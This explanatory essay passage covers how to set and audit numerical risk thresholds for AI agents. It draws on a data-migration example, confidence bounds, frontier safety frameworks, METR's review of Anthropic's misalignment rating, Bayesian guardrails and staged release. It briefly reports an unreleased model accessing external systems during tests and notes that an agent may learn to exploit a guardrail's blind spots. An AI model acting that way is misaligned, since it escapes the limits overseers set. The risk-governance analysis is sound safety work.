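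The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. A developer following the code could adopt a numerical limit if it could justify one. Because each developer writes its own criteria, two developers could both follow the code and accept very different risks.

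### Frequencies and credences

The migration agent's failure probability is a frequency, which the company can estimate by repeating the task. The probability that AI will cause human extinction is a credence about an event that can happen only once. A confidence bound with error level δ does not apply to that event, because nobody can sample test runs of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such credences. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class, but extinction caused by AI has no reference class. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids without having observed a global catastrophe, because they can use physics and data from thousands of smaller impacts to infer how often large ones should occur. No comparable theory exists for AI. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the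 middle half of AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%.

A good record on other questions does not show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, a common scoring rule would need around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. If they forecast the same events, it would still need roughly 100,000, which is more than anyone has made. The rule also heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a very low probability to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose a higher number.

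Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who has defended assigning probabilities to unique events. They object to costly public policies based on numbers nobody can justify to a sceptic, but accept that such forecasts may help companies make private decisions. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They have answered a similar point by saying that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to provide the evidence. But a government that declines to act is also making a decision about the risk, and assigning the burden of proof does not help it estimate the risk.

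Another reader raised a difficulty with any threshold. An asteroid's course does not depend on us, so scientists can calculate the risk as it would be if nobody tried to deflect it. The risk from AI depends on what developers do, and making a system controllable is part of making it useful, so there is no obvious estimate of what the risk would be without safety measures. For a decision about one release, the relevant figure is how much the release would change the risk, and the example rule from Koessler and colleagues takes this form.

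Credences also affect the migration gate, because the company cannot be certain its tests are valid. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that when the estimated probability is low and the stakes are high, the chance of an error in the risk assessment often matters more than the estimate. They find this reasonable but add that no model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so the final figure is always partly a guess.

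Suppose the company thinks there is a 1% chance that its test servers hide a fault that makes the agent destroy the data in half of all real migrations. The probability of losing the next customer's data is then at least 0.5%, a hundred times the threshold of 0.005%, and more clean runs on the same servers won't lower it. Because the fault would be a common cause of losses across migrations, it adds only about one percentage point to the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 migrations. But if it exists and the company doesn't stop the agent, about 500 customers will lose their data.

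## How a fixed threshold behaves as a gate

If the migration agent completes 60 test runs without losing data, its upper bound is 4.9% and it passes the gate. If the company had stopped after 57 clean runs, the bound would have been 5.1% and the same agent would have failed. Three more migrations add very little evidence, but they reverse the decision. The main reason to accept such a rule is that people under pressure to release a product make worse decisions without one.

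### The case for a fixed number

A company that sets the threshold before testing can't move it to suit the result. Otherwise it could see a bound of 6.2% and decide that 7% is acceptable. The bound would still be valid, but the gate would never block a deployment. A fixed threshold also makes the decision easy to audit. Anyone who knows the number of runs and failures and the error level can recompute the bound, and two developers with the same record get the same decision, whatever their reputations.

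The rule is most useful after a bad result. Suppose the company plans 93 runs and allows at most one failure, and the agent loses data twice. The engineers trace one loss to a mislabelled disk and argue that no real customer would have such a disk. They may be right, but nobody checks the 91 clean runs for successes that were due to luck, so accepting such arguments will only lower the failure count. Under the fixed rule, the agent fails the test, and the engineers can repair it and submit it to a new one.

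*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no number or other measurable condition attached. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which would allow all of them to lower their standards together.

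Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it weakens. They found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published policy, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A numerical limit could help courts decide, because it would be much easier to establish that a developer released an agent with an upper bound above 5% than that it released one whose risk was "not acceptable".

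### What a pass leaves out

A pass doesn't show how far below the threshold the risk is. In the earlier cost example, where the agent breaks even at a failure rate of 5%, an agent that fails 4.9% of the time gains $10 per migration on average, and one that fails 0.1% of the time gains $490. The first is barely worth using, but if both complete 59 clean runs, they get the same bound and the same approval. The gate also gives the first agent's developer no reason to improve it once it has passed.

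An approval also doesn't account for later growth in use, because the agent meets the per-task threshold however many migrations it performs. An approval should therefore state how many migrations it covers and expire when the agent reaches that number. The same problem arises when a company approves many systems separately. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) warns that several models may each stay below a catastrophic risk threshold but exceed it together.

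The sudden change at 5% is harder to avoid, because any yes-or-no decision has a boundary. The company can make the boundary matter less by releasing the agent gradually, or by publishing the full record so that customers with more to lose can apply a stricter limit.

### Passing without reducing the risk

A developer can also get an agent through the gate without making it safer, most easily by narrowing the definition of catastrophe. Suppose an agent permanently destroys some customer data in 8% of migrations, but in most of these cases loses only the last hour of orders. If the company counts only the loss of an entire database, the failure probability falls to 0.5%, and the agent's chance of completing 59 clean runs rises from 0.7% to 74%.

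The company should therefore write down the definition before testing, with examples of borderline cases, and have someone outside the development team score disputed runs. If it later changes the definition, it should rescore the old runs and publish both results. Kasirzadeh describes the same temptation at a much larger scale, where a developer could argue for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that its system falls into a lower risk level. Definitions can also vary within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's obligations under Californian and European law, notes that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the company's main safety policy.

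A second way to pass is to make the test tasks easier. If the agent fails mainly on customers whose backups are on shared storage, the company can eliminate most of the measured failures by excluding those customers as "unrepresentative", without making the agent safer. To prevent this, an independent evaluator should draw the tasks at random from real requests after the developers have finalised the agent, and publish the share of tasks of each important type.

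The company can also keep testing until the agent passes, which gives a bad agent repeated chances to pass by luck. It may do this without intending to deceive, by calling a failed test a rehearsal. The remedy is a public register in which the company records, before each test, the version, the number of runs and the number of failures allowed. The company counts a test that it abandons as a failed one.

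Finally, a developer can compare the threshold with the observed failure rate instead of the upper bound. Three losses in 60 migrations is a rate of exactly 5%, so an agent with three losses would pass. An agent with a true failure probability of 8% has a 28% chance of three or fewer losses in such a test, but only a 0.7% chance of no losses, which the proper gate requires. Using the observed rate also makes small tests easier to pass, since a single run without a loss gives a rate of zero. The gate's written rule should therefore name the bound and the confidence level, and the developer should always report the number of runs and failures.

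### RoboGate's zero-collision rule

A robot testing system from 2026 uses fixed limits on observed results. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, describes software that tests robot arms in simulated factory tasks, where the robot has to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. A policy passes only if it meets all five of these limits:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Successful grasps | at least 92% |
| Average time per run | at most 1.1 times the baseline |
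| Collisions | none |
| Dropped objects | at most 3% of runs |
| Missed grasps | at most 1.2 times the baseline |

Kim tested seven learned policies on 68 scenarios, including heavy objects, poor lighting and cluttered tables. If the scenarios were random draws from real working conditions, 68 runs without a collision would give a 95% upper bound of 4.3% on the collision rate. Requiring zero collisions in 68 runs therefore supports only a slightly stronger claim than a 5% gate. A robot that collides in 1% of runs would still have about an even chance of passing.

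The drop limit is weaker still. It allows two drops in 68 runs, which gives an upper bound of 9.0% on the drop rate. A robot that drops 5% of its objects meets the limit a third of the time. Even 68 runs with no drops wouldn't be enough for an upper bound of 3%, which takes 99 clean runs.

A limit of zero observed collisions also penalises thorough testing. A robot that collides once in 1,000 runs has a 93% chance of passing a test of 68 runs but only a 37% chance of passing one of 1,000, so a developer who wants to pass has an incentive to test as little as possible. A gate on the upper bound removes this incentive, because a short test gives a high bound. RoboGate could instead require enough runs without a collision to support a stated limit, such as 299 for 1% or 2,995 for 0.1%. Kim ran 10,000 simulations of a scripted controller in about four and a half hours on one graphics card, so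 longer tests look practical for policies that compute their movements quickly.

Requiring a policy to meet all five limits together is a strength. One version of GR00T, a robot model from NVIDIA, had no collisions, dropped nothing and finished quickly, but it failed the success limit because it didn't pick up any objects in 68 attempts. The same version had succeeded in 97.65% of runs in a different simulator, so a developer free to choose between the two simulators could report either result.

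The choice of conditions also mattered for conventional software. A scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. But in 20,000 runs of a scripted controller on the same type of arm, over a much wider range of weights, friction and obstacles, about one run in ten ended in a collision. Half of the 20,000 runs concentrated on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, so the one-in-ten figure is not an estimate of the collision rate in a factory. Still, a perfect score on 68 chosen scenarios is weak evidence of how a controller will perform in other conditions.

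### What frontier developers do instead

Companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly base release decisions on capability thresholds and written arguments. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards that meet this standard during development as well. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI itself judges how much risk may remain under the "sufficiently minimized" standard.

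OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes the first model the company has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human guidance at each step. The designation triggers stronger safeguards, but it is based on the model's capabilities and doesn't estimate how often its use will lead to harm. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI decided to rewrite the policy behind the designation after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests.

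OpenAI is also adopting safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system with safety cases and a review at each step as a model moves from research to staff use to public release.

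A safety case can include evidence that a failure count leaves out, such as access controls or an analysis of how the model works. But readers may accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is low enough. A bound could be one part of a safety case, alongside arguments that the test tasks resemble real use and that the detector would notice a failure.

Anthropic expresses its conclusions mainly in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed and that, if it exists, catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes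 settings was "low". These words can't show whether the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold since the pilot report.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, examined that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

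Stelling and colleagues distinguish between arguments that a model can't cause the harm, arguments that safeguards would stop it, and arguments that it is unlikely to try. The METR judgement rests mostly on the first kind. A similar argument for the migration agent would be that it is safe because it isn't skilled enough to obtain the administrator's password. That may be a good reason to release the current version, but a more capable successor could invalidate it. Clean runs by an agent that can't do the damage also don't show what a capable one would do.

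The judgement also isn't an estimate of a failure rate, so a second reviewer can't recompute it as she could a bound from 59 runs. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version could have reached a more favourable conclusion.

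Capability thresholds can also be open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for the same kind of risk. Anthropic updated the early warning threshold between its two reports and listed the change.

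A 5% gate can't replace these judgements, but developers could still use fixed thresholds for what they can test repeatedly, such as how often a monitor misses a planted act of sabotage.

### Limits by severity and by expected loss

If a company sets a stricter threshold for errors that affect many customers at once, its evidence will be weakest for the worst failures. Showing that an agent meets a 5% limit on losing one customer's data takes 59 runs without a failure, but showing that it meets a 0.05% limit on losing 100 customers' data takes 5,990. The company would probably have to meet the second limit by preventing the agent from reaching more than one customer's data at a time. Developers could also argue about each boundary between categories, such as whether an error that affects 99 customers belongs in the milder one.

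A gate on expected loss doesn't require sorting failures into categories, and it gives developers credit for reducing damage as well as preventing failures. However, the company has to put a number on harms such as a missing medical record. Expected loss is useful for choosing a threshold, but a separate limit on catastrophes is easier to audit and harder to offset with small gains elsewhere.

### Checking the risk before each action

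A company could check every action before an agent takes it, instead of approving the agent once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that assigns probabilities to many theories about how the world works and updates those probabilities as data comes in. The guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a chance of harm.

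Suppose the agent is about to delete a customer's old database, and the guardrail has three theories about the backup:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance that deletion loses data |
|---|---:|---:|
| The backup is intact | 90% | 0.1% |
| The backup is incomplete | 9% | 10% |
| There is no usable backup | 1% | 100% |

The average chance of harm is 2.0%, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the deletion under a 5% limit. The cautious guardrail uses the highest prediction among the plausible theories. It ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. If α is 5%, it keeps the two most probable theories and the bound is 10%. If α is 0.4%, it keeps all three and the bound is 100%. Both bounds exceed the 5% limit, so the cautious guardrail blocks the deletion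 until the agent has gathered more evidence, for example by restoring the backup.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this bound is never below the true chance of harm at any step, provided that

$$\alpha < \delta \times \Pr[\text{true theory before any data}].$$

The result holds even if the data depend on the agent's earlier actions, but the true theory must be among the guardrail's candidate theories. If that theory has a prior probability of 10%, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.5%. With more candidate theories, α usually has to be smaller, so the guardrail blocks more actions.

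Their experiment illustrates this trade-off. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were 1,024 theories with equal starting probabilities, so a 95% guarantee would require α below about one in 20,000. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. With α close to one, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At these higher settings, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

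The researchers also tested a guardrail that calculated each action's risk from the true theory. With a limit of 10% per action, it still allowed many explosions. If each of the 25 actions in an episode has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is about 93%. Likewise, a migration agent that issues 200 commands, each with the full 5% risk that its limit allows, would almost certainly destroy the data.

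One remedy is to give the whole run a risk budget. Before each command, the guardrail adds the command's bound to those of the earlier commands and blocks the command if the total exceeds 5%. As long as the bounds hold, the chance of a catastrophe in the run is at most 5%, whether or not the risks are independent. The agent can use very little of the budget on reading files and keep most of it for the final deletion. But if the budget runs out halfway through a migration, stopping may leave the customer's data split between two servers.

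Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) account for this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by proposing a guardrail that compares the predicted odds of harm from releasing an output with the odds from withholding it. They also set a threshold for harm from the whole deployment. Their proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor depends on several assumptions about training. In it, they measure harm by what the available evidence predicts, which may differ from what will happen.

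The 2024 proposal is also hard to implement. Computing the probabilities of realistic theories takes a lot of computation, and a neural network that approximates them will make errors. An agent may learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. For a company with a few dangerous commands, a simple rule that blocks every deletion until a program has restored the backup may be a better first step.

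### Releasing the agent in stages

A company can also start with a few customers and expand only as long as no failures occur. Kasirzadeh recommends this for advanced AI, with demonstrable evidence of safety before each expansion. For the migration agent, suppose the first 59 runs use copies of servers, all later runs involve real customers, and the company stops the release at the first failure. The table shows one possible plan.

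| Clean runs so far | 95% upper bound | Migrations in the next stage | Expected failures in that stage, at the bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 4.95% | 91 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 250 | 4.9 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 600 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,000 | 6.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | general release | depends on use |

The company gets nearly all of its evidence from paid work instead of from 2,941 extra tests. The paid work also involves real servers and customers, which no copy fully reproduces. Most bad agents fail early. For example, an agent that loses data in 1% of migrations has a 55% chance of passing the initial test, a 22% chance of reaching 150 clean runs, and less than a 2% chance of reaching 400.

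The company doesn't need to correct for checking the record five times. A bound is too low only if the agent runs without a failure up to a checkpoint where the bound is below the agent's true failure probability. The chance of reaching the first such checkpoint without a failure is less than 5%, and the agent must pass it to reach any later one. This argument works only because the first failure ends the release and a repaired agent has to start its record again from zero.

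The guarantee also requires the customers in each stage to be representative of later ones. Companies tend to begin with volunteers who have small databases, so even 400 clean migrations may be weak evidence that a bank's migration will be safe. Data loss can also take weeks to notice, so the company should wait before it counts a migration as clean.

Staged release detects a bad agent by letting it fail in real use. If the agent's true failure probability is 4.95%, the first stage will reveal this 99% of the time, usually by harming a customer. If the company moves one customer at a time and checks the data before continuing, only one customer is affected. If it moves all 91 at once, it should expect four or five failures.

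Early failures must therefore be recoverable. The company can keep a separate copy of each customer's data where the agent can't reach it, and count a run as a failure if the customer would have lost data without that copy. Such a failure then takes a few hours to repair. If the company counted only permanent losses, the copies would hide the failures it needs to know about before it stops keeping copies.

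Staged release doesn't work in some cases. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't recall them after the first misuse, and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon may cause irreversible harm at the first stage. A small release reduces the opportunities for such harm but doesn't limit its severity, so the developer needs strong evidence of safety before the release begins.

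### Reading a claim that a system passed

When a developer announces that an agent "passed a 5% safety gate", a reader should look for answers to these questions:

1. What counted as a catastrophe, and did the developer define it before seeing any results?
2. Does the 5% apply to a task, a command, an hour of operation or a whole year?
3. Which version did the developer test, and do customers get the same model, instructions and tools?
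4. Who chose the test tasks, and which customers or conditions did they leave out?
5. How many runs and failures were there, and how many of the runs used different scenarios?
6. Is the published figure an upper bound, and at what confidence level?
7. How did the developer detect failures, and how many deliberately planted ones did the detector catch?
8. How many other versions and tests were there, including any that the developer abandoned?
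9. Who set the threshold, and has it changed since the previous release?
10. How much use does the approval cover, and what happens after the first failure?
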